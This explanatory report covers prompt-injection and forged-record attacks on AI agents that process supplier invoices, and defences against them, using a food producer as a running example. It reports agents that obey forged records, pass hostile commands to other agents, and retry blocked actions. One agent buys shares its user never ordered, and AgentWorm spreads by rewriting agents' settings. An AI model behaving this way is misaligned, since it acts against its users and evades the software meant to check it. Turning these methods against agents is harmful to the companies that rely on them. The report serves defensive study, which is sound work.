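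In a simpler test, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered questions about records that contained forgeries. For records in JSON, a common data format, each model gave the attacker's answer between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. On GPT-5.2, the attack still worked 38.8% of the time when the forgery used dollar signs instead of quotation marks. Success rates fell to between 11.8% and 20.0% when the forgery did not form a complete record.

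The attack also worked on three commercial coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers posted a GitHub comment that imitated a second comment by the project's maintainer. When a user asked for the maintainer's fix, the agent chose the attacker's command. Each agent asked for approval before running it, but gave the maintainer's supposed advice as the reason, so a user would probably agree. An employee at the food producer who relied on an agent's explanation when approving payments could make the same mistake.

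Defences designed for injected instructions did little against forged records. Prompt Guard 2, a filter that looks for such instructions, detected none of the 108 attacks. CaMeL, which stopped nearly all of AutoDojo's attacks, let 25.0% of the forged-record attacks through when it did not track where each value came from. With strict tracking it stopped them all, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

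Adding an unguessable random code to each field name took far fewer resources. It lowered the attack success rate to 28.7% and still let the agent complete 83.3% of its tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a transaction history. A food producer whose agent totals a supplier's invoices would face the same problem.

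The attacker has to know roughly how the receiving company's software lays out its records. Choi and colleagues point out that anyone can learn this for an open-source tool, or by running a commercial agent on their own computer. The layout inside the food producer's system would be harder to discover, but buyers that use the same portal software may share a layout.

### Messages sent directly to the receiving agent

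With A2A, the parts maker's agent could message the food producer's agent directly, without a form in between. The protocol leaves much of the security to the companies that use it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, explains that A2A relies on ordinary web standards to check who is sending a message and what the sender may do. The protocol defines the structure of a message but does not examine its contents. It recommends but does not require separate permissions for each skill, which is a kind of task the receiving agent offers.

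Han therefore treats a credential for contacting an agent as permission to write anything into its context, the text that its model reads. The credential does not let the sender use the agent's tools directly, but once the text is in the context, the agent may use them for the sender with all of its own permissions. Unless the food producer sets limits itself, a supplier with access to ask about a late payment could also ask for something unrelated.

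Han measured the risk by having an attacking agent log in to other agents over A2A and try to persuade them to install a program that would hand over private files. The tests combined three versions of the attack, three agent programs and five recent Chinese models, with 20 runs of each combination.

| Outcome | Share of 900 runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 50.1% |
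| The model began, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked it | 9.1% |
| The attacker obtained the files | 27.0% |

When the model complied fully, the software stopped the attack only about a quarter of the time, partly because the model often tried another way to do the same thing after the software blocked its first attempt.

The agent programs ran the same five models, but the attacker obtained the files in 12% of runs on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Hermes puts a warning before each A2A message that the text comes from an untrusted outsider and that the model should not follow instructions in it. OpenClaw adds only the message's source. Claude Code has no built-in A2A support and adds nothing.

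Han then tested the warning separately with one attack on one model, a combination that Hermes had resisted in all 20 runs. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%. The new wording also described the message as routine, which may have reassured the model. Han picked this combination because the agent programs differed most on it, so the warning probably matters less in other combinations.

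When the hostile text was in a tool's description, a warning label also cut the attack's success rate from 95% to zero in 20 runs. When it was in the agent's stored memories, a label cut the rate from 35% to zero.

Written warnings have worked less well in other tests. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to treat other users' messages as data and never as instructions, but this only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 53%. A more specific rule against changing their own settings at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%. The researchers ran only 60 trials for each rule. The warning's position may explain part of the difference from Hermes, which repeats its warning next to every message, while Zhang and colleagues put theirs once in a general settings file. The food producer could easily label each supplier's text as Hermes does, but it should not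 rely on the label alone.

Han's overall rates do not apply directly to a finance department. The tests used general assistants that could install software, which an invoice agent has no reason to do. The attacks followed fixed scripts, and Han designed them to produce a mix of outcomes rather than to succeed as often as possible.

### Do agents obey other agents more readily?

Some models that refuse a command in a document will carry it out when another agent requests it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues at the University of Calabria connected 18 models to a computer's command line and tried to make each one install malware, using the same kind of hostile command delivered in three ways. The command worked on 17 models when a user typed it, on 15 when it was in a document that the agent looked up, and on all 18 when one agent read the document and passed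 the command to a second agent.

Three models therefore resisted the document but obeyed the other agent. Each percentage is the share of models that the attack could compromise, not the chance that a single attempt would succeed. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier.

Both agents in that test belonged to one system, where a request from another agent would normally be legitimate. An agent might be more resistant to a message from a different company's agent, as was often the case in Han's tests. The finding is more relevant inside the food producer, where one agent might read suppliers' submissions and report to a second agent that approves payments. The second agent never receives the supplier's text directly, so any hostile text that the first agent passes on looks like a request from another of the company's own agents.

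Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, appear to have found the opposite. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, and attacked it by 14 routes with 50 hostile texts for each. Text in documents and other tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for text in messages between agents. But they used different texts for different routes, while Lupinacci and colleagues compared routes using the same commands. Agents could therefore trust each other more than they trust documents, even if the best attacks through documents succeed more often.

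Both rates are probably too high for current systems. Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and reported only the highest of the three success rates for each route.

They also tried four defences, which together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. One added a cryptographic signature and a record of earlier contributors to every message, which reduced attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising because a hijacked agent can still sign its own hostile messages. The record of contributors may account for most of the reduction, but the researchers did not test the two parts separately.

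A conversation also gives an attacker more opportunities than a form does. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant used A2A to ask a hostile research assistant for market news. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of questions that led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions and its user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the financial assistant bought ten shares that its user had not ordered. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

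Palo Alto Networks gives no success rates and had not seen the technique used in a real attack. It attributes the weakness to trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. The victim's agent also started the conversation, whereas a supplier's submission starts with the supplier. Something similar could happen if the food producer's agent asked the parts maker's agent to explain an invoice. But Unit 42 had complete control of its research assistant, while the attacker in the running example controls only the text of a poisoned invoice. Unless the hijacked agent could fetch new instructions, that text would have to tell it how to respond to anything the food producer's agent asked.

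### Could the attack spread from company to company?

The receiving agent may have logins to other companies' portals. If the food producer's agent also files invoices with supermarkets, hostile text could make it submit a copy of the same text to each of them. Whether the attack then grows or dies out depends on how many new hijacks each one causes on average:

new hijacks per hijack = partner portals × share read by an agent with outside logins × chance of a hijack

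Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number. Suppose each hijacked agent can log in to 30 portals, agents with outside logins read the submissions at 10% of those portals, and a submission has a 20% chance of hijacking an agent that reads it. Each hijack then causes an average of 30 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6 more. Because this is below 1, the attack dies out after an average of 2.5 hijacks, counting the first.

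If the share is 30%, the result is 30 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the attack tends to grow. After five rounds it would have hijacked about 40 agents on average. Even so, about a quarter of such attacks would die out by chance, assuming that each partner independently has the same 6% chance of being the next victim. With 30 portals and a 20% chance of a hijack, the attack tends to grow if the share is above one portal in six.

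All these figures are illustrative, and 20% is a pessimistic guess, because the hostile text would have to survive one agent's rewriting, hijack the next agent, and make that agent submit copies to its own partners. In Anthropic's tests, a single attack on Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success. At that rate, the result would be only 0.06, even if agents with outside logins read the submissions at all 30 portals.

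The direction of trade also limits the spread. Invoices go from supplier to customer, so the text could pass from the parts maker to the food producer and on to a supermarket. The supermarket sells to shoppers, who don't run vendor portals, so to go further the text would have to travel back to suppliers, perhaps in purchase orders or payment notices. Companies in one industry also share many partners, so later copies would often reach agents that the attack had already hijacked.

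### What AgentWorm adds

Zhang and colleagues built an attack that spreads from agent to agent. They tested it on isolated copies of OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active installations. The hostile text makes an agent save the text in its settings, run it at every restart and send it to other agents in shared chat channels.

All three steps succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least. Zhang and colleagues calculate a reproduction number between 2.0 and 4.2, assuming that each agent meets five others in each round. Their formula multiplies the number of contacts by the success rate. It leaves out the share of agents that read messages and can send them, because every agent in their network meets both conditions, but that share could be small among companies.

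AgentWorm also had more chances to persuade each agent than a portal submission would. It could make three attempts, exchanging up to eight messages in each. On the first attempt alone, success rates ranged from 22% to 62%. An agent usually reads a supplier's form once, with no conversation, although an attacker could file several invoices.

The text can also weaken as agents pass it on. AgentWorm spread through an average of 4.8 agents, out of a possible five, as an add-on package and 4.1 as a link to a web page. When each agent had to write the text out again, the average fell to 3.0 because the instructions became vaguer and less commanding. On a vendor portal, an attached file could pass from company to company unchanged, but an agent might reword an item description or comment.

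Differences between systems are a larger obstacle. When the researchers moved AgentWorm to Hermes, a direct copy failed because Hermes does not load the full text of its add-ons at startup. After they rewrote it, the attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw with the same model. An attack that is already spreading may have nobody to rewrite it. Between the parts maker and a supermarket, the same text might have to work with two different portals, several agent programs and several models.

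Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside their tests, because real channels carry other messages and people may notice a strange request. But they found little sign that owners had prepared for such an attack. OpenClaw has an isolation setting that discards any changes an agent makes to its own configuration, and this setting stopped the attack in every trial. None of the 82 public configuration files they could analyse turned it on, though private installations may differ.

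Shared software would remove much of the protection that comes from differences between systems. If the food producer and several of its customers bought the same finance agent, the attack could spread quickly among them, even if it rarely worked on anyone else's agent.

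## What can the receiving company check before it accepts a submission?

The food producer can check a submission at several points between the login and when a person or program acts on it. Each check suits a particular kind of payload. Permissions and phone calls can stop a false change of bank details, file sanitising removes active content, and showing a document to a model as a picture makes text aimed at a receiving agent less effective. A modest false invoice can get past all of these checks. Researchers have tested the defences for AI agents in simulated environments, while the evidence for the older measures comes mostly from payment fraud by people and from claims by firms that sell the tools.

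### Permissions and renewed proof of identity

The food producer can first check whether the portal's permissions allow the submission. If the parts maker's agent has its own login, the food producer can limit that login to invoices for the parts maker's open orders, up to the value of each order. This blocks many kinds of payload without anyone having to judge their contents, but it doesn't stop a false invoice for an open order or hostile text in an item description.

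The agent might still use an employee's login, so sensitive changes need new proof of identity, even when the user is already logged in. A code sent by text or email adds little protection if the agent receives the codes, as Monk's agent does. A security key that someone has to touch, or an approval on an employee's phone, requires a person. The approval screen should show the new account number, because an employee who sees only a request to confirm a login can't tell what the agent is changing.

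The simplest check is to confirm any change of payment details by calling a known number. IRONSCALES recommends this to buyers and claims that a thirty-second call defeats this kind of fraud. The number has to come from records older than the request, but an attacker using the parts maker's login could change the phone number first and the bank account a week later. The Baltimore thief also started with a contact form. Contact details therefore need the same protection as bank details.

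The food producer has time to call about each of these changes because they are rare. If it receives 20 a month and spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes five hours. An honest supplier might have to wait a day or two, but it seldom makes such a change.

### Fixed forms and schema validation

The portal can next check the submission's form against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a submission must contain and what each may hold, such as a date, an amount or a currency code from a fixed list. Software rejects anything that doesn't fit. A field that accepts only a choice from a list can't carry hostile text, so the food producer could replace a comment box about late deliveries with a menu of ten reasons.

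The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), applies the same reasoning to data leaving government systems. It allows lighter checks on strictly formatted data with no free-text fields, but still requires size limits, keyword checks and a search for unexpected attachments.

Validation checks the format of a submission but not its truth, so a false delivery date can pass. Fixed forms also make it harder for honest suppliers to explain an unusual case, such as an agreed substitute for a part that is out of stock. Some will phone instead, and others will put the explanation in a field meant for something else.

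### Structured invoices under EN 16931

The European standard EN 16931 defines the information in an electronic invoice, so that ordinary software can read it without a language model. The European Commission's *CEN releases new version of the European eInvoicing standard* (2026) announced a revision in March 2026, partly to support automated VAT reporting. Many companies exchange these invoices under the Peppol specifications, which the non-profit association OpenPeppol maintains.

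Peppol's validation rules include checks on tax categories, currency codes and the format of company numbers, down to the check digit in a Swedish organisation number (OpenPeppol, 2026). Depending on the rule, a violation either produces a warning or makes the invoice invalid. These rules catch typing errors and clumsy forgeries, but they would not catch a false invoice that the parts maker's agent produced with the company's usual invoicing software, because its format would be correct.

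The standard also allows free text. Each line has a description of the goods, and the invoice can include a general note. Peppol's rules allow only one note per invoice unless the buyer and seller are both German, but an attacker needs only one.

The note has a legitimate use that looks much like fraud. Some suppliers assign their invoices to a factor, a firm that takes over the right to collect the money. OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing* tells such a supplier to announce the factor in the note, name it as the payee and change the bank account. A thief could follow these instructions exactly in a false invoice to divert the payment. The food producer should therefore treat a new payee on an invoice as a change of bank details and make the same phone call.

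Invoices can also include supporting documents, either as embedded files or as links. OpenPeppol permits PDFs, spreadsheets, images and CSV files (plain-text tables). A receiver must be able to accept an attachment and save an embedded one as a file, but it doesn't have to process the contents. The food producer can therefore keep every attachment away from its AI agent and still comply with the specification.

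Links are harder to check, because whoever controls the website can replace the linked document after the check. Refusing links would inconvenience some honest suppliers. According to the standard, as GEFEG reproduces it, suppliers need links for large attachments and sensitive information.

In November 2025, OpenPeppol removed a passage from the Peppol specification that said suppliers should not attach a copy of the invoice as a PDF or other image. An invoice can now arrive in two versions, and software may pay from the structured data while an employee approves the PDF. The food producer should compare the two and query any difference in the amount or account number.

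### File sanitising

File sanitising, also called content disarm and reconstruction, removes active content from attachments. Nexor, which sells the technology, describes the steps in *Content Disarm and Reconstruction*. The software checks that the file's contents match its stated type and breaks the file into its parts. It removes scripts, macros and embedded objects without trying to decide which are harmful, and builds a new file from what remains. An antivirus scanner, by contrast, mainly looks for signs of known malware.

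Converting a file to a simpler format has a similar effect. The GCSB's examples are turning a spreadsheet into a CSV file and a slide presentation into a series of pictures. The food producer would lose the formulas in a supplier's price list but keep the prices.

IRONSCALES describes a case in which a food service purchasing group received a PDF invoice from a longtime supplier's hijacked mailbox. The PDF contained a script and six actions that could run automatically, but an antivirus scan found nothing. Sanitising the file would have removed the script and actions. It would not have affected the fraudulent request to use new payment details, which was in the email itself.

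Sanitising also leaves most hostile text in place, because it is meant to preserve sentences. It can remove some places where such text can hide. Glasswall's *Content management* lists settings for metadata, review comments and tracked changes, as well as scripts and macros. The sanitiser can also become a target, because it has to open every suspicious file. Everfox, another vendor, warns that an attacker might exploit a flaw in how the sanitiser handles an unusual PDF. The food producer should therefore run it on a computer with no access to its finance systems.

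### Giving the model a picture instead of text

The receiving agent may still need to read an invoice note or a supplier's comment. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose turning such text into an image first. Their software, Pictionary, draws the words in black on white and gives the model only the picture, while the owner's instructions stay as text. Developers mostly train models to follow instructions in text, and images usually appear in training as things to describe. When the researchers gave six models conflicting instructions, one in text and one in an image, the models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image.

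Pictionary draws whatever text the software extracts, so the model would see white-on-white text that a picture of the original page would leave out. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a related trick in which a manipulated font displays one character and gives extraction software another. It also cites PhantomLint, a detector that looks for differences between what a person sees and what a model receives. The food producer could check every PDF this way, since honest suppliers have little reason to send text that differs from what the page shows.

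Zhang and colleagues first tested ten models with seven fixed attack templates. They then used two automated attackers and seven paid experts, who spent 144 hours looking for texts that worked. Finally, they replayed against six models every text these attackers had found, using banking tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one text succeeded, first when presented as text and then as an image.

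| Model | Fixed attacks, all AgentDojo tasks | All discovered attacks, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 14.3% / 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% / 0.0% | 19.0% / 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% / 0.8% | 97.6% / 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% / 7.7% | 83.3% / 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% / 12.3% | 77.8% / 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% / 49.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |

Rendering helped three of the models a lot and the others hardly at all. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each improved by about one case out of roughly 45 banking cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed almost completely open to attack. These are worst-case figures, because an attack counted as successful if any one text from a large collection worked. A single poisoned submission would succeed much less often.

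One of the layouts the human attackers found was a plain invoice, which is what the food producer's agent is meant to read. This fits the earlier evidence that false bills can deceive models that ignore commands. Rendering makes a model less likely to obey an instruction, but the model still has to treat most of an invoice's contents as true to process it.

The researchers also removed a safeguard by telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Under the model's default instructions, no attack succeeded in the trials they report, and the model often held back payments when the details were unclear. The food producer could keep that safeguard by letting its agent stop and ask an employee.

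Rendering offers no protection when a supplier sends a scan or photograph, because the hostile text is already in an image. Models also misread long numbers in images. When copying from images, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92.7% of words containing digits, web addresses or email addresses right, compared with 100% from text. It often repeated or dropped digits in account numbers. Ordinary software should therefore take amounts and account numbers from the structured invoice and leave only the free text to the model. In two other benchmarks, rendering raised the cost of running the agent by 26% to 55%.

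Developers could unintentionally weaken the protection by training models to operate computers through the screen. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on the same 191 documents, given as text and as images. The documents contained commands to add a line to the answer, change its format or replace it. The first two kinds of attack succeeded less often with images on every model. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, still replaced its answer 78% of the time with images, compared with 99% with text. A command to replace the answer could make a receiving agent give a fixed verdict on an invoice, whatever the invoice contained.

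Increasing the font size from 20 to 32 raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points, so a setting that makes account numbers easier to read can also make hostile text more effective. Trying more wordings also helped the attacker. For the command to add a line, the gap between text and images on Qwen shrank from 37 percentage points with one wording to 3 when the attacker could try eight. On GPT-5-nano, the gap remained significant however many wordings the researchers tried.

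When Liu and colleagues ran optical character recognition on the images and gave Qwen the resulting text, the model carried out the commands to add a line or change the format 42% of the time, compared with 1% when it received the images themselves. Many invoice systems routinely use character recognition. A food producer that rendered a document as an image and then passed the recognised text to its agent would lose most of the benefit of rendering.

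### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

A classifier is a smaller model that developers train on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each document, and the buyer sets the threshold above which the software blocks or flags it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more documents from honest suppliers.

Zhang and colleagues compared Pictionary with three earlier defences, using three attack texts on three models. With no defence, at least one of the texts succeeded in 71% to 88% of cases. DataSentinel, which blocks documents it considers suspicious, lowered the success rate to between 59% and 70%. PromptLocate, which tries to delete only the injected passage, made almost no difference. DataFilter, which rewrites the document to remove injections, lowered the rate to between 13% and 32%, and Pictionary lowered it to 3.6% on each model.

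Pictionary's own developers ran this comparison and did not tune the texts to defeat any of the four defences. A determined attacker would probably do better against all of them. DataSentinel's result is still discouraging, because the texts contained open commands, which should be easier for a classifier to recognise than a false bill. AutoDojo's reworded bill, which contained no obvious command, passed through PIGuard unchanged.

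Classifiers are most useful on the short free-text fields that remain after the other checks. A supplier has little reason to address a computer program in an item description, so a flag there is stronger evidence of an attack than a flag on a long technical document. A classifier can't detect a false amount or delivery date, and it doesn't check files for active content.

### Comparison with the supplier's past behaviour

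The food producer can also compare each submission with the parts maker's history. Software records what is normal for that supplier, such as its bank account, typical amounts, billing dates, file types and comment length, and flags large departures. In the food service case, IRONSCALES reports that the only reliable sign of fraud was a long-standing supplier's first request to change its payment details. IRONSCALES sells software that makes such comparisons, so its account is not independent evidence of how well they work in general.

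Comparing a submission with the supplier's past ones works best against a new bank account, a file type the supplier has never sent, or an invoice many times the usual size. It can also catch hostile text if a supplier that normally writes five words in the description field writes 200. It is weak against a false invoice for a normal amount on the normal date, which a hijacked agent could produce by changing one detail of a genuine invoice. It also can't be used for a new supplier, which has no past submissions.

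The food producer could detect a wider attack by comparing submissions from different suppliers. If several unrelated suppliers submitted nearly the same unusual sentence within a few days, it probably came from a shared source. Standard phrases from common invoicing software would produce the same pattern, so the food producer would have to exclude those first.

### How many flags would be wrong?

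When harmful submissions are rare, most of the flags from a check that works by probability are false. In the earlier example, one of the month's 10,000 submissions is harmful, and the check detects 90% of harmful submissions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In an average month:

correct flags = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false flags = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of flags that are correct = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

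More than 99 of every 100 flags would therefore be on honest submissions, even though the check detects most attacks. Lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce this share much more than raising the detection rate. At the same false-alarm rate, even a check that caught every harmful submission would be right in only about 1% of its flags.

| False-alarm rate | Honest submissions flagged each month | Share of flags that are correct |
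|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

A second check on the flagged submissions could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made its mistakes independently, about 0.8 harmful and 1 harmless submission would remain flagged each month, so 45% of the final flags would be correct. But real checks often make the same mistakes as each other. An honest supplier's first invoice from a new factory might have an unusual amount, note and attachment, and could fail several checks at once.

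The food producer can also check a smaller group of submissions by phone. If the harmful submission is one of the month's 20 changes of bank details, a person who phones all 20 suppliers will find it without a classifier. One call in 20 will uncover fraud, which is more than five times the share of the general check's flags that are correct.

Staff could manage the 100 false flags, which would take about 17 hours a month at ten minutes each. Reading all 10,000 submissions for five minutes each would take about 833 hours. The greater risk is still that staff will come to expect false flags. The food producer could test their attention by adding harmless practice attacks and recording how many staff notice.

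### When to delay and when to reject

The receiving company should immediately reject a submission that breaks a fixed rule, for example by omitting the order number or using a forbidden file type. The rule is clear, and an honest supplier can correct the mistake and resubmit. A flag based on probability should normally only delay a submission. With the error rates above, automatically rejecting flagged submissions would turn away about 100 honest ones a month to stop roughly one harmful one.

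Peppol already has separate messages for querying an invoice and rejecting it. In OpenPeppol's *Invoice status code (UNCL4343 Subset)*, "under query" means that the buyer has stopped processing the invoice until the supplier answers a question, and another code means that the buyer rejects it. OpenPeppol's *Business rules for Peppol Invoice Response transaction 3.1* requires a reason code with either message, so the supplier does not have to guess why its payment has stopped. The reason can be general, since telling a supplier exactly which phrase triggered a classifier would also tell an attacker what to change.

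A short delay often does the supplier no harm. If payment is due in 30 days and the food producer resolves the query in two, it can still pay on time. Delay does more harm when the submission is a shipment notice for a part needed today to fix a broken machine. The food producer could then accept the delivery and hold only the related payment. It should also watch for suppliers that its checks flag repeatedly, because a small firm with unusual paperwork could otherwise face a query every month.

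The receiving agent should not read a submission while it is on hold, even to summarise it for the employee who will review it. The receiving company should send its query to a named person at the parts maker, using contact details already on file, because the hijacked agent might answer a query sent to the portal account.

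## How can the receiving company limit what an accepted submission sets off?

The food producer should assume that some harmful submissions will get past its portal, and set up its systems to limit the damage they do. It can compare each submission with records the supplier doesn't control, and it can restrict what its own AI agent may do after reading one. Researchers have tested such restrictions in simulated environments, though not with a vendor portal. Comparing records is ordinary accounting practice, but its value against a hijacked agent is inferred from how it works.

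The assumption is realistic. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) concludes that no defence based on prompting alone removes the risk in financial work, although its tests used invented documents and only 90 trials per setting. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully solve prompt injection and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

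### Matching an invoice to its order and delivery

In a three-way match, software compares an invoice with the purchase order and the buyer's own record of what arrived. Suppose the food producer orders 200 bearings at $45 each and its warehouse counts 200. The software passes an invoice for $9,000, but holds one for 220 bearings, or for an order nobody placed, until someone resolves the discrepancy. More convincing wording doesn't help the attacker, because the order and the warehouse count come from the food producer.

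The match is a weaker check if the supplier's login can influence the order or delivery records. Suppliers can file shipment notices through the portal, so if the software accepts a notice as proof of delivery, an attacker with a hijacked login can supply two of the three documents. Warehouse staff should therefore record deliveries themselves. The receiving agent should have no permission to edit orders or delivery records, because hostile text could make it edit them to produce a match.

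Some false invoices still pass. Buyers usually tolerate small differences so that rounding or freight charges don't block payment. With a 2% tolerance, a supplier that bills $480,000 a year could overcharge by up to $9,600 without failing a match. For services such as machine repairs, the warehouse has nothing to count, so the buyer relies on an employee to confirm the work. Matching also doesn't check where the money goes, so if the attacker has already changed the bank account, the payment for a perfectly matched invoice goes to the attacker.

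Legitimate invoices also fail often. At the 19.9% exception rate in Ardent Partners' 2026 survey, 10,000 invoices a month would produce about 1,990 problems of all kinds, or about 95 each working day. At five minutes each, resolving them would take 166 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Staff who clear that many innocent mistakes may also clear a false invoice, especially if a comment on it gives a plausible excuse.

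### Calling the supplier and holding the payment

A call to a known phone number is the strongest check on a new bank account, but if the employee reads out the new account number and asks for confirmation, a busy clerk at the parts maker may simply agree. It is safer to ask for someone responsible for the parts maker's bank accounts and have that person read the account number from the bank's own paperwork, because the hijacked agent may have altered the parts maker's records as well. The call won't help if that person is dishonest or if the payload doesn't change the bank details.

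A payment hold gives people time to discover a mistake. The food producer could wait ten days before the first payment to a new account and immediately notify the supplier's existing contacts of the change. Waiting does not help by itself, and in Baltimore a hold would have helped only if someone had contacted the real vendor in the meantime.

A hold adds even less protection against an ordinary false invoice, because an invoice due in 30 days already waits that long, usually without anyone looking at it again.

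### Rules in the payment system

The receiving agent normally asks another program to make a payment or change a record. That program should check the request against its own data rather than rely on the agent's report. Amit (2026) illustrates why in *From Recon to Free Flights*, using a fictional travel agent that may book a flight only after a successful payment. The attacker places a fake payment result in the conversation, and the agent accepts it. Amit recommends that the booking software look up the transaction in the database.

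The same remedy would stop a supplier's comment that imitates the purchasing manager's approval. The agent might accept the comment as genuine, but the food producer's payment system would check its own records and find no approval. The payment system could also block duplicate payments, payments above the matched amount, and payments to unverified accounts.

The payment system has to make these checks every time. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an invented example in which a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at startup. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components uses those permissions to reach account records, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

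These rules can't stop a request that satisfies all of them, such as a small overcharge. They also need something to compare the request with. If the agent marks a forged safety certificate as valid, the food producer's software may have no other record of the test, unless it can check with the laboratory that supposedly carried it out.

### A reader that cannot act

The part of the agent that reads suppliers' text doesn't need any permissions. In a safer design, a model with no tools reads the submission and fills in a few typed fields, such as an order number, a quantity, an amount and a currency chosen from a list. Ordinary software discards anything that doesn't fit. A separate part of the agent, which never sees the original text, then acts on those fields. Hostile text may still fool the model that reads it, but a field that holds only a number can't contain an instruction.

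The fields have to be narrow, because a 200-character summary could carry a new instruction to the part of the system that has the permissions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, for a coding agent that reads documentation written by strangers. They suggest strict limits, such as 30 characters for a name, which make an attack unlikely but not impossible.

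A typed field can also be false, since a fooled reader can report in the required format that a certificate is valid. The food producer should therefore use the reader only for facts that the supplier is entitled to state, such as the quantity it is billing for. Staff, or software with other evidence, should decide whether the goods meet the specification.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) supports this approach over trying to make a single model resist injections. An agent in its tests ignored ten kinds of open command, but leaked secret data in up to 100% of trials when the same request read like part of the task. Separating the planner from the reader and limiting the agent to a list of permitted destinations each reliably stopped the leaks. SecAlign, a published method of training models to resist injections, did not reliably stop them. A similar list at the food producer would let the agent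 send messages only to contacts already on file.

### CaMeL's data rule on a supplier's invoice

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025. It is the design from the AutoDojo tests that keeps its planning model away from untrusted text. The planning model writes a short program that calls a reader when it needs something from that text. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks these labels against the company's rules and allows or refuses the action.

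Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of such a rule for payments:

payment allowed only if recipient and amount are both free of untrusted data

Suppose the parts maker's hijacked agent files an invoice for order 7731. The invoice lists a thief's bank account, and its item description contains instructions for the receiving agent to take extra actions. The food producer's software instructs its agent to pay the invoice, and the planning model writes an unsafe program that takes the payment details from the invoice itself.

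| Step in the program | Result | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|
| Take the order number from the request | 7731 | Food producer |
| Load the invoice for that order | The whole invoice, including the hostile text | Supplier |
| Have the reader extract the total | $9,000 | Supplier |
| Have the reader extract the bank account | The thief's account | Supplier |
| Pay that total to that account | Refused | Both values come from the supplier |

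The hostile text never reached the planning model, so it could not add a step to the plan. The false account got through because the reader correctly copied it from the invoice. The rule caught it at the end, because a value stays tied to its least trusted source however often the program copies or reformats it.

The same rule would also block an honest invoice, which states its own total and often its own account. The food producer needs a program that takes the price from its order, the quantity from its warehouse, and the account from its verified supplier file, and uses the invoice only for comparison. The rule is practical for payments because three-way matching already requires a trusted source for the amount, but a safety certificate usually has no second source to check it against.

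Untrusted text can also influence a choice that the program already contains. If the program approves a delivery when the reader finds the paperwork complete and queries it otherwise, hostile text could cause the approval. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL prevents the text from adding new actions, but someone still has to decide which choices may depend on what a supplier writes.

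Nikolaou and colleagues add software that checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as blocking one action until another has confirmed it. With a suitable rule, it could reject any program that pays before looking up the delivery record.

The labels also have to stay attached to any text the agent saves. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile text saved in an agent's memory can return in a later session as trusted guidance. This could happen at the food producer if its agent copied a supplier's comment into the notes on that supplier and later loaded the notes as company data. Chang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who compromises a trusted source can avoid the restrictions on untrusted ones. The food producer should therefore label everything from the parts maker as untrusted, however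 long the two have done business.

### How well CaMeL works in tests

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Later tests, including AutoDojo's, also show CaMeL stopping nearly all attacks, but often with a larger drop in task performance.

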